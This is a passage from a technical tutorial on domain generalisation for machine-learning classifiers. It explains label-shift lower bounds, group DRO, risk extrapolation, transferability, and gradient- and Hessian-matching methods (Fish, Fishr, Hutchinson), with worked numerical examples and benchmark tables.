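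In this example half the inputs are positive in both domains. Different label proportions cause a separate problem that no choice of matched features can avoid. Suppose 50% of patients at the source hospital have pneumonia and 90% at the target. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier using them predicts pneumonia for the same share $q$ of patients in both. Its source error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ and its target error at least $|q - 0.9|$, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source error has $q = 0.5$ and is wrong on at least 40% of target patients.

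Partial matching constrains the errors less than full matching does. If the domain classifier can represent every rule that the label predictor can, the shares of source and target cases predicted ill can differ by at most half the true distance $d$, so the source and target errors add up to at least $0.4 - d/2$. This minimum is 0.3 at a distance of 0.2, while at 1.6 there is no constraint. At small distances, where matching looks most successful, reducing the distance further therefore raises the minimum combined error.

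Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Their bound is looser than the direct count, giving a minimum of only 0.07 for perfectly matched features in the pneumonia example. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a similar result that methods combining matched features with low source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. This matters less when the difference is small. With proportions of 50% and 55%, the minimum total error is only 0.05.

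Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on four pairs drawn from three sets of digit images with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory would predict this pattern, although matching digits to the wrong classes could also cause a decline. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that the effect was stronger when the label proportions differed more, which supports the explanation based on proportions.

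The same difficulty arises when training makes features independent of a known variable, such as the hospital or the year. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, show that this may not reduce test error and can increase it, because features with the same distribution in every hospital or year may still relate differently to the label in each.

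### Reweighting and class-conditional matching

One way to handle different label proportions in the source and target is to reweight the source before matching features. In the pneumonia example, source patients with the disease receive a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those without it receive 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source then has 90% positives, like the target, so matching their features no longer forces an error.

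The target proportion has to be estimated from unlabelled data. One can use the share of patients classified as ill, much like the share of X-rays with a shadow in the earlier label-shift example. But this works only if each class looks the same in both hospitals. If the new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier, the classifier labels some healthy patients as ill, and the method counts them as extra cases.

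*Generalised label shift* weakens this assumption by allowing the images to change, as long as the distribution of the learned features within each class stays the same. This covers differences in style, such as between photographs and sketches, if the feature extractor removes them. The corresponding penalty matches source horses to target horses and source dogs to target dogs, instead of matching all animals at once.

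Class-conditional matching requires the class of each target image, and in practice it uses the network's own predictions. CDAN similarly gives the domain classifier the label predictions along with the features, and it beat DANN by 5.5 points on Office-31 and 8.2 on OfficeHome. But the predictions must already be mostly right. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a classifier makes no errors on the source data but mislabels every target input. Its predicted positives still have the same features in both domains, as do its predicted negatives. The estimated label proportions also match, so neither class-conditional matching nor correcting for label proportions would change anything.

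## Penalising unequal loss across training domains

Matching features ignores how the labels relate to the inputs, so the target error can be high even when the features match completely. With several labelled source domains, a method can instead compare the losses across them. If an X-ray classifier has a loss of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.7 at another, something it relies on probably differs between them, and its loss at a third hospital may be higher still. This approach requires no target data, but it usually requires a record of which domain each training example came from.

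The simplest version of the penalty assumes that the target is a mixture of the source domains in unknown proportions. The loss on the target is then an average of the domain losses, weighted by those proportions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The gap estimate is the difference between the largest loss and the average training loss. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on three equally large domains, the average is 0.4 and the gap estimate is 0.3. Adding the two gives the largest loss, 0.7, so training with this penalty minimises the loss on the worst domain.

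The assumption is sometimes realistic. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) treats each combination of clinical tests as a group. The proportions of these groups in the training data depend on doctors' test-ordering habits, which change over time. The assumption is much less plausible for PACS, because no mixture of photographs, cartoons and paintings produces a sketch.

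### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this idea to large networks. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, looks for the weights that minimise

$$\max_g \hat L_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat L_g$ is the average training loss on group $g$. A group can be a domain, but it can also be any other labelled subset. On Waterbirds, the four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. The model does not receive the group label at test time.

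An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. They instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeat these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
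4. Take an ordinary training step on the example, with its gradient multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1 and the last has a loss of 1.0. If the step size is 0.1 and the losses stay fixed, the last group's weight reaches 0.45 after each group has been sampled ten times. In real training, the extra weight lowers that group's loss, which slows the growth of its weight. The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges for convex losses, which deep networks do not have.

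The objective is still in use. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts it to private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example.

### When the network fits every group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds and two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Blond men are rare, so a model can often predict hair colour from gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must classify whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can rely on them too much. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

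| Regularisation | Training objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

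With standard regularisation, training with either objective gave at least 99% accuracy on every group of training examples. When every group's training loss is near zero, the largest loss almost equals the average, so the gap estimate is also near zero. But on CelebA the actual gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group was 59 percentage points. The network had fitted the few training examples of blond men without learning to recognise others. This is sampling error within a group, which comparing training losses between groups cannot detect.

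Strong weight decay prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues used 10,000 times the default strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On Waterbirds, training on average loss left the worst group with a training accuracy of 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Stopping after one pass through the images had a similar effect. On MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help but early stopping did.

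Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO needs strong regularisation to improve on ordinary training. Their results support this for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO beat ordinary training by 17 points with the standard settings. The gains under strong regularisation are also somewhat inflated, because strong weight decay made ordinary training much worse on the rare groups. When they tuned each method separately on Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%. Balancing the groups in the training data came within a few points of group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that low training loss on minority groups doesn't guarantee test accuracy there, and that group DRO can produce a classifier about as biased as one from ordinary training.

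### The group adjustment

Weight decay reduced the gaps without making them equal. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group and by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an explicit gap estimate to the loss of each group:

$$\max_g \left\{\hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

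Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. The square root comes from bounds on sampling error, which generally shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

| Group in Waterbirds | Training images | Adjustment, $C = 1$ | Adjustment, $C = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.074 | 0.147 |
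| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.134 | 0.267 |

These counts add up to 4,795, the total that Sagawa and colleagues give. All four appear in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), which swaps the names of the two bird types. *SwordBench* (2026) lists the two small groups with the correct names.

Suppose the training loss is 0.10 for landbirds on land and 0.05 for waterbirds on land. Without the adjustment, the landbirds are the worse group. With $C = 1$, the adjusted losses are 0.117 for the landbirds and 0.184 for the waterbirds, so training concentrates on the 56 waterbirds until their training loss is 0.117 below that of the landbirds.

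The adjustment does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the average loss would have no effect. It works in group DRO because it changes which group counts as the worst. It can't replace strong regularisation, though, because a network with zero loss on every group has no loss left to reduce.

With the adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 images, so the largest adjustment with $C = 1$ is 0.027, and the gaps were already more equal than on Waterbirds. The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$. At $C = 4$, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

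The formula only roughly estimates the real gaps. It implies that the gap for the smallest Waterbirds group is about 8 times the gap for the largest, but the measured accuracy gaps differ by a factor of about 15. This comparison is imprecise because accuracy and loss need not behave alike.

Choosing $C$ is a more serious problem. Sagawa and colleagues chose it by worst-group accuracy on a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and water. According to the counts in *SwordBench*, that set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. The strength of the estimate therefore depended on labelled data that resembled the test data much more than the training data did. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

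Group DRO also needs someone to define the groups, but it seems to tolerate some mistakes. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same weight decay.

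Changes within a group are harder to handle, because group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but assumes that the data within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. PDE dropped by about 34.7%, even though it had slightly beaten the paper's proposed method on the original data. The proposed method held up better, but it was designed for this kind of shift.

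### Extrapolating beyond the known domains

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger et al., 2020) allows the target to be more extreme than any source domain. This can matter in problems such as Coloured MNIST. In the paper's version, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the target.

A model that uses only colour therefore has error rates of 20% and 10% on the source domains, while the best model based on shape has 25% on every domain. Group DRO would choose colour, because its worst error rate is lower. But the two source errors show how the colour model's error changes as colour becomes less reliable. Extrapolating from them gives 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, which is the colour model's error on the target. The same calculation for the shape model gives 25%. The calculation works because the target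 distribution is eight times the first source distribution minus seven times the second. The target is not a mixture of the source distributions, because mixture weights cannot be negative.

The *minimax* version of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, allows negative weights down to a chosen limit $-a$ and minimises the worst result. With $m$ source domains, the objective is

$$(1 + ma)\max_i \hat L_i(\theta) - a\sum_{i=1}^m \hat L_i(\theta).$$

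With $a = 0$, this is group DRO. In the Coloured MNIST example, with error rates as the losses, any $a$ above 0.5 favours shape over colour.

Krueger and colleagues found a penalty on the variance of the losses simpler, more stable and more effective. This version, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \hat L_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat L_1(\theta), \dots, \hat L_m(\theta)\bigr).$$

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on three source domains and another has 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The uneven model has the lower mean loss, 0.40 against 0.45, but the variance of its losses is 0.047, against 0.002 for the even model. With $\lambda = 10$, the V-REx objective, which is the sum of the losses plus $\lambda$ times their variance, is 1.67 for the uneven model and 1.37 for the even one. The even model has the lower objective for any $\lambda$ above 3.3.

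The even model has twice the uneven model's loss on the easiest domain. V-REx is designed to allow this, since a model that performs exceptionally well on one domain may be using something that only works there. Group DRO would also choose the even model here, because its worst loss is lower. In the colour example, V-REx needs a much larger penalty weight $\lambda$. With error rates as the losses, the colour model has a variance of only 0.0025, and $\lambda$ must exceed 80 before V-REx chooses the shape model.

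On the target domain of Coloured MNIST, V-REx scored 68.7% and MM-REx 66.1%, against 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ordinary training. These results are less decisive than they look, because Krueger and colleagues reused settings from earlier work and note that some of the results involved tuning on the test set. They also ran V-REx in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, choosing settings on source data only.

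| Method | Coloured MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The suite averages over several held-out domains, so its Coloured MNIST figures are not directly comparable with the 68.7%. Still, the gain from V-REx almost disappears in the suite. One likely reason is that choosing settings by source accuracy favours models that use colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the two domains where the correlation is strong. A value of $\lambda$ that would help on the target then gives lower source accuracy and is not selected.

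### When extrapolation works

The extrapolation in the colour example is exact because the target continues the same change that separates the two source domains. If the target had rotated digits instead, the source losses would contain no information about it. Krueger and colleagues assume that the target differs from the source domains in the same ways that the source domains differ from each other, though not necessarily by the same amount.

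They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model with equal losses across domains must have learned how the label depends on its causes:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The domains differ through interventions on the inputs, and the process that produces the label from its causes stays the same.
- The label is equally predictable for every input.

For linear models, the theorem requires three distinct interventions on every input variable, or 30 interventions for ten variables. PACS has three source domains, and its images have thousands of pixels, so this theorem offers little reassurance about image benchmarks. A more general theorem covers nonlinear models but assumes equal losses across infinitely many domains, and Krueger and colleagues present it only as a source of insight.

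Unequal noise violates the third condition. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.10 at one hospital and 0.40 at a second, where the scanner is blurry. With $\lambda = 10$, a model that achieves both minimums has a V-REx total of 0.50 + 0.225 = 0.725. A model with losses of 0.20 at the first hospital and 0.40 at the second has a total of 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Minimising the V-REx total therefore selects the second model, even though its loss is twice as high at the first hospital and no lower at the second.

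Group DRO has a milder version of the problem. The worst loss is 0.40 for both models, so the objective does not favour the better one. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx performed poorly on artificial linear datasets where noise varied. Invariant risk minimisation, which penalises gradients instead of differences in loss, has an advantage in such cases.

### Transferability

One solution is to compare *excess risk*, which is the loss in each domain minus the best achievable loss there. In the blurry-scanner example, the better model has zero excess risk at both hospitals, so it no longer appears unequal. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the developers of MDD) bases its definition of *transferability* on excess risk. A source is transferable to a target if every classifier that is near-optimal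 on the source is also near-optimal on the target.

Write $L_S^*$ and $L_T^*$ for the lowest source and target losses in a set $\Gamma$ of classifiers that are near-optimal on the source. The transfer measure is the largest increase in excess risk:

$$\max_{h \in \Gamma}\bigl[(L_T(h) - L_T^*) - (L_S(h) - L_S^*)\bigr].$$

This measure can be small even for domains that look very different. In one of their examples, inputs to the left of zero are positive and inputs to the right are negative. The source has 10% of its inputs on the left, and the target has 90%. Because the label proportions differ so much, the source and target errors of any classifier using perfectly matched features would add up to at least 80%. But a classifier on the original inputs with its threshold at zero classifies every input correctly in both domains. Moving the threshold right by 0.01 adds 0.9 percentage points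 to the source error and 0.1 to the target error, and moving it left by the same amount does the reverse. Near-optimal classifiers on the source therefore stay near-optimal on the target.

The target loss of any classifier in $\Gamma$ is at most its source loss plus $L_T^* - L_S^*$ plus the transfer measure. Suppose a classifier's source error is 5%, the lowest errors are 3% on the source and 8% on the target, and the transfer measure is 4 percentage points. The target error is then at most 5% + 5% + 4% = 14%. The two lowest errors cancel, as a proof by Zhang and colleagues shows, so the 9 points added to the source error are the largest rise in error from source to target for any classifier in $\Gamma$. Zhang and colleagues show that this bound is tighter than that of Ben-David and colleagues, but computing it requires target labels.

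For training, they therefore compare source domains with one another. The network consists of a feature extractor and a classifier $h$ with weights $\theta$, and the objective is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \hat L_i(\theta) + \max_{\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert_2 \le \delta}\Bigl[\max_i \hat L_i(\theta') - \min_i \hat L_i(\theta')\Bigr].$$

Each training step works like this:

1. Copy the current classifier.
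2. Find the source domains on which the copy has the highest and lowest loss.
3. Change the copy's weights to widen the difference between these losses, without moving further than $\delta$ from the original.
4. Repeat the previous two steps, typically 20 or 30 times.
5. Keep the copy fixed. Update the feature extractor to reduce both the average loss and the widened difference, and update the original classifier to reduce the average loss.

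The search resembles the uphill step in SAM, but it changes only the classifier and increases the difference in loss between two domains instead of the loss itself. The objective compares raw losses, not excess risks, so a noisy source domain can look like a failure to transfer, a problem the definition avoids. The theoretical guarantee covers only targets whose features and labels follow a mixture of the source distributions, so it is no broader than the assumption behind group DRO.

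The same search can test a trained network if it includes labelled data from the target domain. The table shows results on PACS, with art as the held-out domain, before and after moving the classifier's weights by up to 0.2 in the direction that widens the difference in loss. CORAL here matches the source domains to one another, and Mixup trains on blended pairs of images.

| Method | Target accuracy, before | Target accuracy, after | Best source accuracy, before | Best source accuracy, after |
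|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 74.3 | 63.3 | 96.1 | 94.9 |
| Group DRO | 83.1 | 75.8 | 97.6 | 95.8 |
| V-REx | 84.8 | 67.0 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
| CORAL | 83.1 | 80.7 | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| Mixup | 86.1 | 66.3 | 99.7 | 96.4 |

After its weights were moved, V-REx lost 18 points of accuracy on the target domain but only 3 on the best source domain. Penalising unequal losses at one setting of the weights evidently does not prevent large differences at nearby settings. It is less clear how much this matters, since training did not choose those settings. Mixup had the highest target accuracy before the move and lost the most after it, so the drop in this test is a poor predictor of a network's accuracy at its trained weights.

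Zhang and colleagues report that their training algorithm made networks about as robust to the test as CORAL did, and more consistently across four datasets. However, the algorithm is slow. On PACS they ran it for 8,000 training steps with 30 inner steps each, while the other methods ran for 5,000 ordinary steps. On OfficeHome and a large satellite-image dataset, they started from networks already trained with other methods, so the penalty's effect there is hard to isolate. Each dataset also had only one hidden domain.

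### Comparing images of the same object

All of these methods need domain or group labels. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, assume that the domain is unknown but that some training images show the same object under different conditions, such as several photographs of one person. They group images that share a class and an identity, and penalise the variance of the prediction or the loss within each group. Only a small fraction of the images need an identity label.

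The reasoning is that photographs of the same person with the same label differ mostly in *style*, such as brightness, posture or image quality. If the loss is 0.1 on a sharp photograph of someone wearing glasses and 0.9 on a blurred one, the variance is 0.16, and reducing it makes the network rely less on sharpness. The penalty does not apply to differences between people, so the network can still use the *core* features that identify the class.

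Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen show the danger of relying on style by training a network to detect glasses. They lowered the quality of the training images in which people wore glasses. An ordinary network then had an error rate of 2% on similar test images, but 65% when the people without glasses had the low-quality images instead. Their theory shows that, with enough data, the penalty protects against shifts in style. In practice, this protection depends on which conditions vary within the groups. If every photograph of a given person is equally blurred, blur adds no variance within that person's group, so the penalty cannot reduce the network's reliance on blur.

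## Favouring updates that also help a held-out domain

Even when the current weights give equal losses across the source domains, the next training step can lower the loss at one hospital and raise it at another. Another family of methods therefore favours updates that reduce the loss on several domains at once. Their gap estimate is the change in loss on a domain that did not contribute to the update.

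### A trial step on some of the source domains

MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation), the method in *Learning to Generalize*, imitates a domain shift within every training step:

1. Split the source domains into a training part $A$ and a held-out part $B$.
2. Compute the gradient $g_A$ of the loss on $A$.
3. Take a trial step of size $\alpha$ to the weights $\theta - \alpha g_A$.
4. Measure the loss on $B$ at these trial weights.
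5. Return to the original weights and change them so as to lower the sum of the two losses.

Training repeats this with new splits. The objective is

$$\hat L_A(\theta) + \beta\,\hat L_B(\theta - \alpha g_A),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the held-out loss counts. Its exact gradient requires second derivatives, because the trial weights themselves depend on $\theta$.

For a small step, the loss on $B$ changes by approximately the slope times the distance moved. Writing $g_B$ for the gradient on $B$ at the original weights, the objective becomes

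$$\hat L_A(\theta) + \beta\,\hat L_B(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary training losses on both parts. The last term rewards a positive inner product between their gradients, which means a step that lowers the loss on $A$ also lowers it on $B$.

Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) on the training part and (−0.5, 1) on the held-out part, and the step size is 0.1. The trial step moves the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers the training loss by about 0.10. The inner product of the two gradients is −0.5, so the held-out loss rises by about 0.05 and the gap between the two losses widens by about 0.15. With $\beta = 1$, the last term adds 0.05 to the objective. If the held-out gradient were (0.5, 1), the same step would lower the held-out loss by about 0.05, and the term would subtract 0.05 from the objective.

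This penalty is already in units of loss, but it estimates the effect of a single small step rather than the whole generalisation gap under domain shift. It also favours large gradients as well as aligned ones, since doubling both gradients quadruples their inner product.

On PACS with AlexNet, MLDG raised average accuracy on the hidden domain from 67.24% to 70.01%. The largest gain was on sketches, from 53.08% to 58.96%. With the trial step set to zero, which leaves only the sum of the two losses, the average was 67.93%, so about 2 points of the 2.8-point gain came from the trial step. A variant that used the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ignores their length, reached 68.43%. The baseline here was lower than those in the MetaReg comparisons, the best of which scored 69.28%, so MLDG's advantage over a stronger baseline might be under a point.

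MLDG did better on a control task with more source domains. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with nine pole lengths as domains, six for training and three hidden. On the hidden lengths, MLDG earned an average reward of 165 out of 200, compared with 97 for the baseline of training on all six lengths together. But the baseline was very unstable, with a standard deviation of 73, and training on a single random pole length earned 134, also more than the baseline.

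### Fish

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, put the inner product into the objective for every pair of source domains. They subtract the average inner product, multiplied by a constant, from the training loss. Minimising this directly again requires second derivatives, so they propose a cheaper approximation called Fish:

1. Copy the current weights.
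2. Put the source domains in random order.
3. Update the copy with an ordinary training step on a batch from the first domain, then one from the second, and so on.
4. Move the original weights part of the way towards the copy.

It isn't obvious why ordinary steps should increase the inner product. With two domains and step size $\alpha$, the first step moves the copy by $-\alpha g_1$. This changes the second domain's gradient from $g_2$ to about $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Averaged over both orders, the total movement is

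$$-\alpha(g_1 + g_2) + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2).$$

The first part is ordinary training. The bracket in the second part is exactly the gradient of $g_1 \cdot g_2$, so the copy also moves towards weights where the two gradients are better aligned. Shi and colleagues prove the general version for small step sizes.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the aim with a small linear problem. A stable feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain, while other features reach 97% in one domain and fail elsewhere. Plain training scored 97% on the source and 57% on the target, and Fish scored 93% on both. In another test, the network classified shapes whose colours revealed the answer, with a different pair of colours in each domain. Fish exceeded 90% accuracy on the target with 10 source domains, while plain training needed about 40 domains to reach 95%. The domain labels were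 essential in this test, because Fish's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, the same as guessing, when they grouped the images at random instead of by domain.

Grouping by domain mattered less on real images. Random grouping lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on PACS and 2.1 on OfficeHome, and made no real difference on VLCS. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, with settings chosen on source data, Fish averaged 67.1% over seven datasets, against 67.0% for plain training and 66.8% for MLDG. Compared with plain training, Fish gained 1.5 points on DomainNet and lost 2.1 on TerraIncognita.

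The results on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts in real data, were more varied. On online comments, accuracy for the worst demographic group rose from 58.1% to 72.8%. On medical images from five hospitals, average accuracy rose from 70.5% to 74.7%, but the result for plain training varied by 12 points between runs. Fish did worse than plain training on camera-trap pictures from 324 locations and no better on reviews by 7,676 people. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of domains. This is an awkward weakness because the method should benefit from seeing more domains, though Fish visits only a few in each round of updates.

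Evidence on how reliably Fish aligns gradients is also mixed. Shi and colleagues measured a rising normalised gradient inner product on the coloured shapes. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that on Coloured MNIST and PACS, the angles between the Fish update and the domains' gradients fluctuated considerably, and the domains' gradients were less correlated than under plain training.

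### Fishr and the spread of gradients

Two domains can have the same average gradient even when the gradients of their individual examples disagree. Suppose two images at one hospital have gradients of 0.9 and 1.1 for some weight, and two at another have −1 and 3, so both averages are 1. Lowering the weight slightly reduces the loss on both images at the first hospital, but at the second it reduces the loss on one image and increases it on the other.

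Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare the variance of the gradients instead of the average. For each source domain $i$, they compute a list $v_i$ with the variance of the per-example gradients for each weight. The penalty for $m$ domains is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \lVert v_i - \bar v\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of these lists. In the example the variances are 0.02 and 8, so the penalty is 15.9.

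Matching variances also tends to equalise the losses, because larger losses usually produce larger gradients. For the last layer's bias terms, the penalty reduces to a version of V-REx with squared error as the loss. Matching variances tends to match curvature too. On Coloured MNIST, Ramé and colleagues found that the gradient variances were almost exactly proportional to the diagonal of the Hessian. If curvature differs between domains, a small change in the weights can be harmless on one and harmful on another. For example, if the curvature in some direction is 1 for photographs and 100 for cartoons, moving 0.1 in that direction from a shared minimum raises the loss by 0.005 on photographs and 0.5 on cartoons.

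Ramé and colleagues usually apply the penalty only to the last layer, so it adds only 2.7% to the training time on PACS. By their account, Fish takes several times as long as plain training. They also train without the penalty at first so that the network can learn useful features before the penalty restricts it.

On the target domain of Coloured MNIST, Fishr scored 71.2%, close to the 75% possible from shape alone, while plain training scored 14.0%. A version of Fishr that penalised only the earlier layers scored 73.8% on the target, but 70.0% on grey digits and 65.6% on the source domains. A network that ignored colour would score about the same on all three, so this one had probably learned to use colour in reverse, which helps on the target because the correlation is reversed there.

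In the test suite, Fishr averaged 70.8% over seven datasets, compared with 68.7% for plain training. Both figures rely on the oracle rule, which chooses settings using labelled target data and which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. Most of the gain came from Coloured MNIST, where Fishr was 11 points ahead. On the five standard multi-domain image datasets, the average gain was 0.7 points.

### Hessian alignment

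Methods that match average gradients have a further problem near the end of training. At a minimum shared by all domains, every average gradient is zero, so the gradients match even if the loss surfaces have different curvature, as measured by their Hessians.

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023), connect this to the transfer measure, the largest increase in excess risk from source to target among near-optimal source classifiers. If the source and target losses have the same minimum, and $\delta$ is the largest distance from it that the near-optimal classifiers reach, then the measure is at most about

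$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\lVert H_T - H_S\rVert_2.$$

The norm is the largest difference in curvature in any direction. If that difference is 10 and the distance is 0.2, the excess risk can rise by at most about 0.20.

The theorem applies to the classifier's last layer, for which the loss must be strongly convex. The more restrictive condition is that the source and target losses share a minimum, so that the same last layer is best for both. This excludes cases such as Coloured MNIST with colour among the features. Hemati and colleagues add a gradient penalty to bring the minima closer together, but neither penalty can include the target, so both match the source domains to one another.

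The full Hessian is too large to compute at every step, so they offer two shortcuts. The first, HGP, matches the product of the Hessian and the gradient. This takes little computation, but its effect weakens as the gradient shrinks. The second uses Hutchinson's method to estimate the diagonal of the Hessian. It draws a random list $r$ of plus and minus ones, multiplies the Hessian by it, and multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of $r$. For two weights, the first entry is $h_{11} + h_{12}r_1r_2$. The second term averages to zero over many draws, which leaves $h_{11}$. They use 100 draws per domain.

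The table shows accuracy on the hidden domains. The settings come from leave-one-domain-out cross-validation on the source domains, which is a fairer rule than the one used for the Fishr averages above.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 77.2 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 40.6 |
| MLDG | 77.2 | 82.9 | 66.1 | 41.0 |
| CORAL | 78.7 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 41.1 |
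| Fishr | 78.2 | 85.4 | 67.8 | – |
| Hessian–gradient product | 76.7 | 82.2 | 67.5 | 41.1 |
| Hutchinson | 79.3 | 84.8 | 68.5 | 41.4 |

Fishr and the Hutchinson version gained between 1.0 and 2.8 points on the first three datasets. These gains are better evidence for the two methods than their results on Coloured MNIST. MLDG gained almost nothing. CORAL, which matches only features and their covariances, came close to the Hutchinson version on every dataset except PACS. Hemati and colleagues explain this by showing that the Hessian of the last layer contains the same covariances, weighted by the network's predictions.

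In an ablation with sketches as the held-out PACS domain, matching only gradients gave 77.0% accuracy, matching only Hessians 79.4%, and matching both 81.4%. The extra accuracy requires more training time. On Coloured MNIST, the Hutchinson version took about four times as long as plain training and 2.5 times as long as Fishr. It scored 74.0% on the target domain but only 61.7% on the source domains, which again suggests that the network relied on colour in reverse.

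### The one-step generalisation ratio

An update can also fail to help on new data because the training gradient contains noise. Liu and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2020, the *one-step generalisation ratio*. It is the expected fall in test loss after one gradient step, divided by the expected fall in training loss. A ratio of 0.5 means that half the improvement carries over to new data.

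For a small step, the training loss falls in proportion to the squared length of the training gradient. The test loss falls in proportion to the inner product of the training and test gradients, the same quantity that MLDG uses. For parameter $j$, let $\bar g_j$ be the average gradient over the whole distribution and $\rho_j^2$ the variance of the gradient between examples. With $n$ training examples, the noise in the training gradient has variance $\rho_j^2/n$. It adds to the squared length but not, on average, to the inner product, because the test examples have independent noise. The ratio is therefore

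$$R = \frac{\sum_j \bar g_j^2}{\sum_j (\bar g_j^2 + \rho_j^2/n)}.$$

For a single parameter, the fraction of the improvement that carries over is $n r_j/(n r_j + 1)$, where $r_j = \bar g_j^2/\rho_j^2$ is the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*. With 100 examples, half of the improvement carries over when the ratio is 0.01, and 99% when it is 1.

The definition assumes that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, so the two gradients differ only because of sampling noise, and the ratio $R$ always lies between 0 and 1. In the MLDG example, the held-out loss rose by 0.05 while the training loss fell by 0.10, which corresponds to a ratio of −0.5. The formula can't produce a negative value, however large the domain shift.

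### GENIE

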